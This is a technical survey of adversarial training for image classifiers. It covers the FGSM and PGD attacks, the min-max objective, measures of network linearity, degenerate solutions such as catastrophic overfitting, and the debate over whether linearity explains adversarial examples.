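# Near-linear classifiers and degenerate solutions of adversarial training

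## Adversarial examples, the min-max objective and what nearly linear means

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In image recognition, for example, a neural network may give different labels to two copies of a photograph that look identical to a person. Adversarial training defends against such inputs. For each training example, it looks for the small change that most worsens the classifier's prediction, then fits the classifier to the changed example. Much of the research uses two small datasets, MNIST (greyscale scans of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

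Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. A single-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

Researchers first guessed that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they respond to small changes too much as a linear function would. Yet training networks to resist attack makes them more linear, although this explanation would suggest the opposite. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found that for the same change of input, networks trained this way passed through up to five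 times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks.

Linear functions can be steep or flat, which resolves some of the tension. A constant function is perfectly linear, and no perturbation changes its output. But "linear" also refers to several different properties of a network, and a network can have one without the others.

### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier for $k$ classes takes an input vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and returns $k$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the logits. It predicts the class with the largest logit. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss, which for most classifiers is the cross-entropy:

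$$L(\theta, x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\,z_j - z_y}\Big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct class. The loss depends on the logits only through the gaps $z_j - z_y$, and it is close to zero when the correct logit exceeds all the others by a wide margin.

A fully connected ReLU network computes its logits in layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of biases, and applies the ReLU function $\max(t, 0)$ to every coordinate. The output layer does the same without the ReLU. A hidden unit is "on" when the input to its ReLU is positive and "off" otherwise.

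The attacker may change each coordinate of the input $x$ by at most the budget $\varepsilon$. The perturbation $\delta$ therefore satisfies $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, and the allowed inputs fill a box around $x$ called the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, count a perturbed input as an adversarial example only if a reference classifier, which stands in for human judgement, gives it the same label as the original. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the images apart.

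How much can a perturbation inside the box change a linear function $w^\top x$? The change is $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$, and each term is at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$, which the attacker reaches by setting $\delta_i$ to $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ according to the sign of $w_i$. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

The sum of absolute values $\|w\|_1$ is the $\ell_1$ norm, and this identity makes it the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With $w = (3, -1, 2)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the function by 0.6.

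### FGSM and PGD

For a network, the search for the worst perturbation of one input (the inner maximisation) has no such formula, because the loss is not linear in $x$. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, pretends that it is. It replaces the loss by its tangent at $x$ and applies the identity above with the gradient in the place of $w$:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

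FGSM needs one gradient computation. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that FGSM is the closed-form solution of the linearised problem, so it solves the original problem accurately when the loss is locally linear.

Goodfellow and colleagues observed that FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation for logistic regression, the linear classifier with two classes. The loss there is curved, but it is a decreasing function of a single linear quantity, the margin, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. This argument fails with three or more classes because each gap $z_j - z_y$ is a separate linear function, and the corner of the box that maximizes one gap may not maximize another. Exactly linear logits therefore do not guarantee that a one-step attack finds the worst perturbation.

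Projected gradient descent, PGD, drops the pretence and takes many small steps, with a new gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the box, which for the $\ell_\infty$ ball means clipping every coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the box. On MNIST they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 and 7 steps of 2, both on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget.

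FGSM and PGD would agree if the loss were linear across the box, so the gap between them is a rough test of linearity. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly, 32.7% after FGSM and 3.5% after 20 steps of PGD. FGSM's single step caused most of the drop in accuracy, but for about three images in ten it ended far from the worst point in the box.

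### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The min-max objective takes the largest loss that any allowed perturbation of $x$ can cause and averages it over the data. Training looks for the parameters that make this average smallest. Part of the objective's appeal is the guarantee that, if the worst-case loss at an input is small enough, no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer there, whichever method the attacker uses.

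Nobody can solve the problem directly for a deep network, so training alternates between the two halves:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each example, which gives a perturbed input $x + \delta$.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the perturbed inputs.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the parameters, and start again with a new batch. The old perturbations are now stale, because the network has changed.

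Step 3 needs justification because the worst perturbation depends on the parameters, and the step ignores that dependence. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a classical result on functions of the form $\max_\delta g(\theta, \delta)$. By this theorem, where the maximiser is unique, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of $g$ at the maximiser, with the maximiser held constant. The theorem assumes a differentiable loss and an exact maximiser, and adversarial training has neither. Mądry and colleagues argued in response that the kinks of a ReLU network occupy a set of measure zero, and reported that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their training runs.

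They also tested whether PGD comes near the true maximum. For a handful of images from each dataset, they restarted it from 100,000 random points in the box. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods will not find much better perturbations. The team concedes that it cannot exclude an isolated higher maximum. The networks they trained on PGD examples kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they ran.

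Adversarial training depends on the attack in step 2 finding a point close to the worst one in the box. If the attack returns a point far from the worst one, the parameter update lowers the loss there but doesn't guarantee a lower loss in the rest of the box. Replacing PGD with FGSM reduces the computation needed for training several-fold (one extra gradient per update instead of seven in the CIFAR-10 setting), but FGSM is an adequate substitute only as long as the loss stays close to linear.

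### Locally linear and globally near-linear

A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into regions on each of which the logits are a linear function plus a constant. The reason is simple. Once we know which hidden units are on and which are off, each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or returns zero, and what remains is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions:

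$$z(x) = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1\, x + c .$$

The matrices $D_i$ are diagonal, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, and the vector $c$ collects the biases. Crossing from one region to the next flips at least one diagonal entry. A unit is stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every perturbation within the budget. If all hidden units are stable around some input, the whole perturbation box lies in one region and the logits are exactly affine there.

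A network is *locally linear* at an input when one affine function, which may differ from input to input, approximates it well over the box around that input. A network is *globally near-linear* when the same affine function approximates it well at all inputs of the data distribution. Deep networks can have the local property without the global one. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can be constant near each training point and still give different training points different outputs. Such a network would be exactly linear in the box around each training point but would not be globally near-linear. A network can also be globally near-linear without being locally linear. Perturbed inputs are not draws from the data distribution, so a network might follow one affine function on the data and bend sharply just off the data.

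Local linearity determines whether one gradient step finds the worst perturbation, while global near-linearity limits how much of its capacity the network uses. A network close to a single affine function can separate little more than a linear classifier can.

### Measuring linearity

The most literal measure of linearity counts the affine pieces along a segment between two inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur gave an exact method, ExactLine, which follows the segment through the network layer by layer and records every point where the input to some unit crosses zero. Their toy example is a network with two output units that takes a person's age and income. Between a 20-year-old earning $30,000 and the same person at 30 earning $50,000, one unit switches on one third of the way along and the other switches off at two thirds, so the segment has three pieces. Dividing the number of pieces by the segment's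 length gives a density that can be compared between segments. But Petersen and Zech show that for networks with random biases, the expected number of pieces along a line grows roughly as the number of layers times the number of neurons, so raw counts are of little use for comparing different architectures. A count also gives a barely perceptible kink the same weight as a sharp one.

A second measure is the error of the tangent approximation, the difference between the true value of a function $f$ at $x + \delta$ and the value that its tangent at $x$ predicts. Here $f$ may be a logit or the loss. Sotoudeh and Thakur approached it through gradients. Having found that images and their FGSM counterparts lie on different pieces, they recognised that the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only a roughly constant gradient, and they compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in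 each piece on the way to the adversarial example. The average discrepancy exceeded 250%, which they took as further evidence against the linear explanation. There is a gap in that inference. The tangent error equals

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top \delta = \int_0^1 \big(\nabla f(x + t\delta) - \nabla f(x)\big)^\top \delta \; dt ,$$

so only the part of the gradient's change that points along $\delta$ counts, and changes of opposite sign cancel. Gradients can fluctuate a great deal while the tangent still predicts the output tolerably well.

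Agreement between gradients at nearby points takes less computation to measure. It is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at $x$ and at a random point in the box, averaged over inputs. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* calls this quantity gradient alignment. It equals one for a model that is linear inside the box and falls to about zero when the gradients are nearly orthogonal. Because the cosine ignores gradient length, a two-class linear classifier scores exactly one even though its logistic loss is curved, which is the right result for judging whether FGSM works.

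The last measure is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its gradient changes as the input moves. Inside one affine piece the logits have no curvature, and the loss has only the mild curvature of the cross-entropy formula. The rest of the curvature is at the kinks between pieces, where second derivatives do not exist. In practice one therefore estimates curvature by a finite difference, $\|\nabla_x L(x + hv) - \nabla_x L(x)\| / h$ for some unit direction $v$, with a step $h$ long enough to cross some kinks. For a smooth loss whose second derivative along $\delta$ never exceeds $c$, the tangent error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} c \|\delta\|_2^2$, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length. An FGSM step has length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is about 1.7 on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates and a budget of 8/255. A perturbation too small to see in any one pixel is therefore fairly long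 in Euclidean length, which is the length the bound depends on.

### Three kinds of degenerate solution

The word "degenerate" fits three different things that can happen to the min-max objective.

In a *trivial inner problem*, one gradient step solves the inner maximisation exactly, as it does for logistic regression. The min-max objective then reduces to an ordinary fit with a penalty on the weights.

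In a *constant-classifier collapse*, the classifier that minimises the objective gives the same output for every input. A classifier that gives ten balanced classes equal logits has a loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ at any budget, and above some budget a model of limited capacity cannot achieve a lower loss. Mądry and colleagues saw this in small convolutional networks, which learned to classify under ordinary training but converged to predicting one fixed class when trained against PGD.

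A *masked solution* has low loss on one-step attacks but high loss elsewhere in the box, because the loss curves sharply near the data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) identified it as a second global minimum of FGSM training, alongside the robust one. A network can reach this solution suddenly during training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

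When the classifier is linear, the inner problem is trivial and training can produce a constant classifier. The masked solution arises when the classifier is no longer linear, because FGSM can miss the high-loss points in the box only if the gradient at the data has stopped pointing towards them.

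## Why linear classifiers in many dimensions are vulnerable

The most damaging perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ box changes a linear score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on one feature of this formula: the budget limits each coordinate separately, but the changes add up over all the coordinates. If the weight vector has $n$ entries whose average absolute value is $m$, then $\|w\|_1 = mn$ and the attacker can shift the score by

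$$\varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n .$$

The limit on each coordinate does not depend on the number of inputs $n$, so for fixed $m$ the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose that a linear classifier for two digits has weights of size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change to lower the correct digit's score, each pixel lowers it by 0.002, and all of them together lower it by 1.57. A logistic classifier that gave the correct digit a score of 1, which is a probability of 73%, would give it 36% after the attack. Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only $0.002 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.056$.

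Goodfellow and colleagues measured perturbations coordinate by coordinate because digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should therefore not respond to changes below that precision, but a linear classifier does if enough of them line up with its weights. They compared this to accidental steganography (hiding a message in an innocent-looking image), because the signal that matches the weights determines the output even when much larger signals are present.

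The formula covers only linear models. To extend it, Goodfellow et al. hypothesised that neural networks are too linear to resist the same kind of perturbation. Designers choose ReLU units, and maxout units (which return the largest of several linear functions), because nearly linear parts are easy to optimise, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay in the range where the sigmoid is nearly linear. If the hypothesis is right, a perturbation computed from a linear approximation should fool a neural network too.

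### One-step attacks on MNIST

That perturbation is called FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST with a budget of 0.25, which they considered fair because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. Softmax regression, the linear classifier for more than two classes, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at a budget of 0.1, on data rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

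For contrast, they tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose output is high near a learned centre and falls off with distance in every direction. It misclassified 55.4% of the digits perturbed to fool it, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. The linear explanation predicts this difference, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data and an RBF score does not. Similarly, on inputs of pure Gaussian noise, the maxout network assigned a probability above one half to some digit 98.35% of the time and softmax regression did so 59.8% of the time, while the RBF network never did.

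However, the RBF result only weakly supports a remedy. An RBF unit tolerates little variation in its input, so it generalises poorly. When the team built deeper models with quadratic units, every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had high training error.

Three other remedies failed. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples aimed at the whole ensemble. A generative model, which also learns what the inputs look like, misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples. Adding random noise to the training images left the error on adversarial examples at 86.2% when every pixel moved by exactly plus or minus 0.25, and at 90.4% when the noise was uniform. Noise helped little because random changes mostly cancel, as in the 784-pixel example, and almost never produce the shift that the attacker produces.

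A one-step attack can succeed even if the loss is not linear along the step, because the loss only has to be high enough to change the answer at the corner of the box that the gradient picks out. The success of these attacks therefore does not by itself establish the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues examined linearity more directly by varying the size of the FGSM step over a wide range for a single digit and plotting the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits were conspicuously piecewise linear in the step size, and the wrong answers held over long stretches instead of appearing in small pockets. However, the plot covers only one image and one direction, and the counts of affine pieces by Sotoudeh and Thakur are evidence against the linear explanation.

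### Whether different networks resemble the same linear classifier

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one model also fools others with different architectures or training data, and the models often agree on the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. Linear classifiers learn similar weights from different subsets of the data, so a perturbation in a direction that fools one should fool the others. They thought extreme nonlinearity could not explain transfer, since there is no reason for several highly nonlinear functions to make the same mistakes on inputs outside their training data.

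To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to softmax regression and the RBF network. When the maxout network misclassified an example, softmax regression chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. They acknowledged that most of this difference comes from the models' different error rates. On examples that the maxout network and the model compared with it both got wrong, softmax regression chose the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

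The comparison between 84.6% and 54.3% is the main evidence, and it is moderate. The RBF network, which has no linear form, still agreed with the maxout network on more than half of their shared mistakes. It agreed with softmax regression at a similar rate, 53.6%, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Another possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so any working classifier tends to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linearity explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes. The test used only perturbed digits, so it cannot establish global near-linearity, which concerns ordinary digits.

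### Image resolution and the size of the score

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attacked the argument at its centre. The shift $w^\top\delta$ may grow with the number of inputs, they wrote, but so does the score $w^\top x$ that it has to overturn, and the ratio of the two stays constant. What matters for a linear classifier with bias $b$ is the smallest budget that flips its answer:

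$$\varepsilon_{\min}(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_1} .$$

If we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with a block of $k$ identical copies, and give each copy $1/k$ of the original weight, the number of inputs grows $k$-fold. The numerator and the denominator don't change, so the smallest budget doesn't either.

Tanay and Griffin confirmed on real digits that having about fifty times as many inputs did not make a linear classifier easier to attack. They trained a linear support vector machine, which is a linear classifier that looks for the widest margin between two classes, to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. They interpolated the larger images from the smaller ones and added a little noise to both sets. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. To make 99% of the test digits come out wrong, they needed perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small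 images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

This refutes the claim that the number of inputs is enough by itself. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, kept the linear explanation but changed the arithmetic. The product $\varepsilon m n$ grows in proportion to $n$ only if the average weight $m$ stays fixed, and in practice it doesn't. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of $1/n$, so that the size of a unit's output does not depend on how many inputs feed it. A typical weight then has size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the shift grows as

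$$\varepsilon \cdot n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n} .$$

The score stays at a constant size because random weights make most of its terms cancel. The ratio of the shift to the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, though more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues claimed. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. If the weights shrink from the 0.02 of the earlier MNIST example in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, a budget of 0.007 is enough to shift the score by about 1.5. The MNIST attacker needed a budget of 0.1 for a similar shift. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.007 to fool GoogLeNet, an image classifier for photographs.

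Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for a wide class of feedforward ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary training and training on PGD examples, but weakened and eventually vanished as regularisation grew stronger. They attributed the growth to the classifier rather than the images, because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, which should make the task easier.

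The two results are consistent because their weights vary differently across neighbouring pixels. Tanay and Griffin's classifier learned a smooth weight pattern that looked the same at both image sizes. With smooth weights, the picture's score and the shift caused by the perturbation grow in the same proportion as the image gets larger. Independent random weights change sharply between neighbouring pixels, where the picture hardly changes. An attacker can match the perturbation to these weights, so the shift grows faster than the score.

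Recent experiments on deep networks support a dimension effect. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of architectures, including some built for robustness, with perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The higher the resolution, the less distortion the attacks needed for a given success rate. Several theorems derive such an effect from the geometry of high-dimensional space, but they assume that each class is spread smoothly over that space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as the resolution rises, which weakens the case for applying the theorems to real images. They leave open whether the data or the networks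 cause the effect. Their result does not contradict the one on 3s and 7s, which used a linear classifier and interpolated digits.

### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin constructed a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples, which shows that linear behaviour is not sufficient to produce them. Their images measure 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left half and equal weights on the right. Pushing a black image toward the boundary turns its right half grey, and pushing it further turns that half white, which makes the image a real member of the other class.

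The formula for $\varepsilon_{\min}$ also applies to this case. With a weight of 1 on each of the 5,000 pixels on the right, a budget of 0.1 shifts the score by 500, far more than in the MNIST example. But the two classes differ by 5,000, so the boundary is 2,500 away from each, and the attacker needs a budget of 0.5. That budget is large enough to turn any image grey, so no classifier could resist it. Linearity is therefore not sufficient for vulnerability, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues wrote. Their formula for the shift is correct, but vulnerability depends as much on the distance between the classes as on the number of inputs.

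### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin then asked what makes a boundary lie close to the data. They compared linear classifiers with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector $u$ points from one average to the other. Assuming that a linear classifier's boundary passes near the midpoint of the two averages, they defined the strength of its adversarial examples as the angle between its weight vector and $u$.

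Natural images do not vary equally in all directions. Neighbouring pixels are alike, for instance, so patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel vary little from image to image. Let $z$ be such a direction of low variance, and tilt the boundary by adding a multiple of $z$ to the weights:

$$w' = w + t z .$$

If all the data have the same value along $z$, the extra term is the same constant for every image, and the bias can cancel it. Every image then keeps its score and label, so the numerator of $\varepsilon_{\min}$ stays the same. But the denominator grows with the norm of the weights, so a large enough $t$ brings the boundary arbitrarily close to the data without changing the test accuracy.

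The result is nearly the same when the data vary slightly along $z$. In one of their examples, the data follow a normal distribution whose variance along $z$ is a millionth of its variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of 0.2% of the points. For a point with no component along $z$, the same tilt reduces the Euclidean distance to the boundary more than sixfold.

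Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilted boundary to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With regularisation, the support vector machine's weight vector deviated from $u$ by 3% of a right angle. Without it, the classifier separated even the noise images, and the deviation rose to 97%. The perturbations that fooled the unregularised classifier were barely perceptible and looked like high-frequency noise, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs.

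Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s of MNIST at seven strengths of regularisation. The deviation rose steadily as regularisation weakened, from about 5% of a right angle to 92%. Test error was lowest at intermediate strength. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero while test error grew. The adversarial perturbations of well-regularised classifiers were visible and interpretable, resembling the average 3 minus the average 7. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the adversarial examples of such classifiers are different from those of deep networks, and milder. They conjectured that those of deep networks come from a nonlinear version of tilting.

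The conjecture is compatible with the linear explanation and adds a reason for large weights in directions the data hardly use. Tilting happens to a flat boundary and needs no nonlinearity, and the attacker exploits it through the same sum of small changes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a similar account, in which linearity makes gradient-based attacks possible but vulnerability depends on which directions are sensitive. It traces the sensitive directions to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

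Overfitting is the weaker part of the theory. Tanay and Griffin conceded that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively, and that an ordinary penalty on the weights helped only when the classifier worked on raw pixels. After PCA whitening, which rescales the data to equal variance in every direction, their regularised classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of length about $10^{-18}$ could flip its answers. Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the data manifold as well, the surface in image space on which natural images lie. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites this result against explanations that place the problem outside the data.

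### Weight decay compared with adversarial training

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer of a maxout network and dismissed it, because even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error stuck above 5%, while adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 worked well.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, thought one trial on an undescribed network was not enough to settle the matter, so they returned to the simplest example in the original argument, logistic regression on 3s and 7s. The original classifier had an error of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after FGSM at a budget of 0.25. They set the initial weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and trained briefly with a penalty on the $\ell_2$ norm. The FGSM error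 fell to 59%, and the clean error rose to 4%. Training from random weights with a heavier penalty also gave a clean error of about 4%, and the FGSM error was 64% with an $\ell_2$ penalty and 43% with an $\ell_1$ penalty. All of these classifiers were as linear as the original, and Galloway and colleagues took this as support for rejecting the linearity hypothesis.

A penalty on the size of the weights can help, even though doubling both $w$ and $b$ leaves the boundary unchanged, because it changes how much each image contributes to the loss. Since $w^\top x + b = \|w\|_2\, d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the signed Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary, the logistic loss depends on distances multiplied by $\|w\|_2$. When the weights are large, only images on the wrong side of the boundary or very near it contribute to the loss, so training fits the boundary to them. When the weights are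 small, all images contribute almost equally, and the boundary settles near that of the nearest centroid classifier. Adversarial training with perturbations of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$ instead subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the distance of every correctly classified image, which moves the data toward the wrong side of the boundary. A large enough $\varepsilon$ moves all of the data across, and training becomes unstable. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights replaces the $\ell_2$ norm.

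Adversarial training protected better than weight decay against FGSM itself. Logistic regression trained on FGSM examples with a perturbation size of 0.25 correctly classified about 71% of attacked digits and about 96% of clean ones. But it had concentrated its weights on a few pixels, and an attacker could defeat it by setting roughly twenty well-chosen pixels to full brightness. The classifier with weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks.

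The improvement is consistent with the linear explanation. It follows from the formula for $\varepsilon_{\min}$, since a boundary closer to that of the nearest centroid classifier leaves more separation per unit of $\|w\|_1$. The remaining error of 59% is still worse than the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Galloway and colleagues argued that at this budget the attacked digits are ambiguous even to people, because the average 3 is visible in a perturbed 7 and vice versa, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had called such images easy to read. This disagreement doesn't affect the explanation for the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that the original 99% error reflected poor regularisation as well as linearity.

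The team repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network that had 0.4% as many parameters as the large network of Mądry and colleagues. They trained it on PGD examples with weight decay. FGSM and PGD did nearly the same damage to it, which suggests it was the more locally linear of the two. Even so, it was more accurate than the large network for perturbation budgets above 40 on the 0 to 255 scale, and when the team randomly swapped 26% of the pixels, it kept 63.1% accuracy against the large network's 31.7%. The large network was more accurate at the smaller budgets, including the budget of 8 it had trained for. Because the small network was trained on PGD examples as well as with weight decay, the result does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

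### Changing the linearity and watching the accuracy

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested the linear explanation in a controlled experiment. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, varying only the weight decay. Stronger decay makes the weights smaller, which they took to mean weaker linearity. They then attacked each network with FGSM at a range of perturbation budgets.

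The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the budget grew, with no consistent ordering. If linearity caused the errors, stronger decay should have given higher accuracy throughout. The curves for average confidence were well separated. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity is related to the high confidence of the mistakes, but that the accuracy curves alone could not show that linearity causes the mistakes.

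However, the experiment did not vary linearity, because a ReLU network with small weights is just as piecewise affine as one with large weights. Galloway and colleagues had already pointed out that, in a network of $l$ layers without biases, multiplying every weight by $\lambda > 0$ multiplies all the logits by $\lambda^l$. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predictions don't change on any input, perturbed or not, but the softmax probabilities become less extreme when $\lambda < 1$. To the extent that weight decay only rescales a network, it should separate the confidence curves without consistently ordering the accuracies, which is what Li and colleagues observed. Their result is therefore little evidence for or against the linear explanation.

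A second experiment, by Li and colleagues, came closer to changing the functional form. It replaced the linear weights in the last layer with units that respond to the distance from stored patterns, as in an RBF network. It also dropped the requirement that the output probabilities sum to one, which forces a classifier to favour some class even on an input unlike its training data. Networks with these last layers kept higher accuracy at large attack budgets, and their confidence fell as the budget grew. This agrees with the RBF results of Goodfellow and colleagues. But the experiment changed two things at once, and its only attack was FGSM, chosen because it is weak and makes differences easy to see. A nonlinear last layer can make a one-step attack fail without removing the high-loss points from the box, so the gain in accuracy may be partly an artefact.

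Their clearest result came from training the same deep architecture on three sets of eleven classes. The classes were bands of pixel brightness in the first set, ordinary object categories in the second, and photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures in the third. Robustness increased with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them, and was highest for the brightness bands and lowest for the styles. It fell when they made the brightness bands overlap. The brightness bands were the hardest set to attack even though they are linearly separable, like Tanay and Griffin's black and white half-images.

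## Why ordinary training leaves fully connected networks close to linear

Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that neural networks are nearly linear from how easily a one-step attack fools them. Theorists have since proved versions of this claim for simplified networks, most with a single hidden layer. Some proofs rely on the random weights that training starts from, some on the order in which gradient descent learns, and some on input directions absent from the training data.

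### Random weights

The simplest case is a network that has had no training at all. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with $m$ hidden units and one output, whose sign is the predicted class:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, \psi(w_i^\top x).$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function, and each $a_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The entries of each weight vector $w_i$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, so the vector has length about 1. The input has Euclidean length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1.

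With ReLU units, the random signs make most terms cancel, and the output has a typical size of 0.7 however many units there are. The gradient with respect to the input also has length about 0.7. If the network were exactly linear, a step of length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, typically about 1, in the direction that shrinks the output fastest would bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer step would flip its sign. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. An input with that many coordinates has length 55, so the step changes it by less than 2%.

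Bubeck and colleagues proved that, for any fixed input, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the random weights, one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, and its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$. This perturbation is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$.

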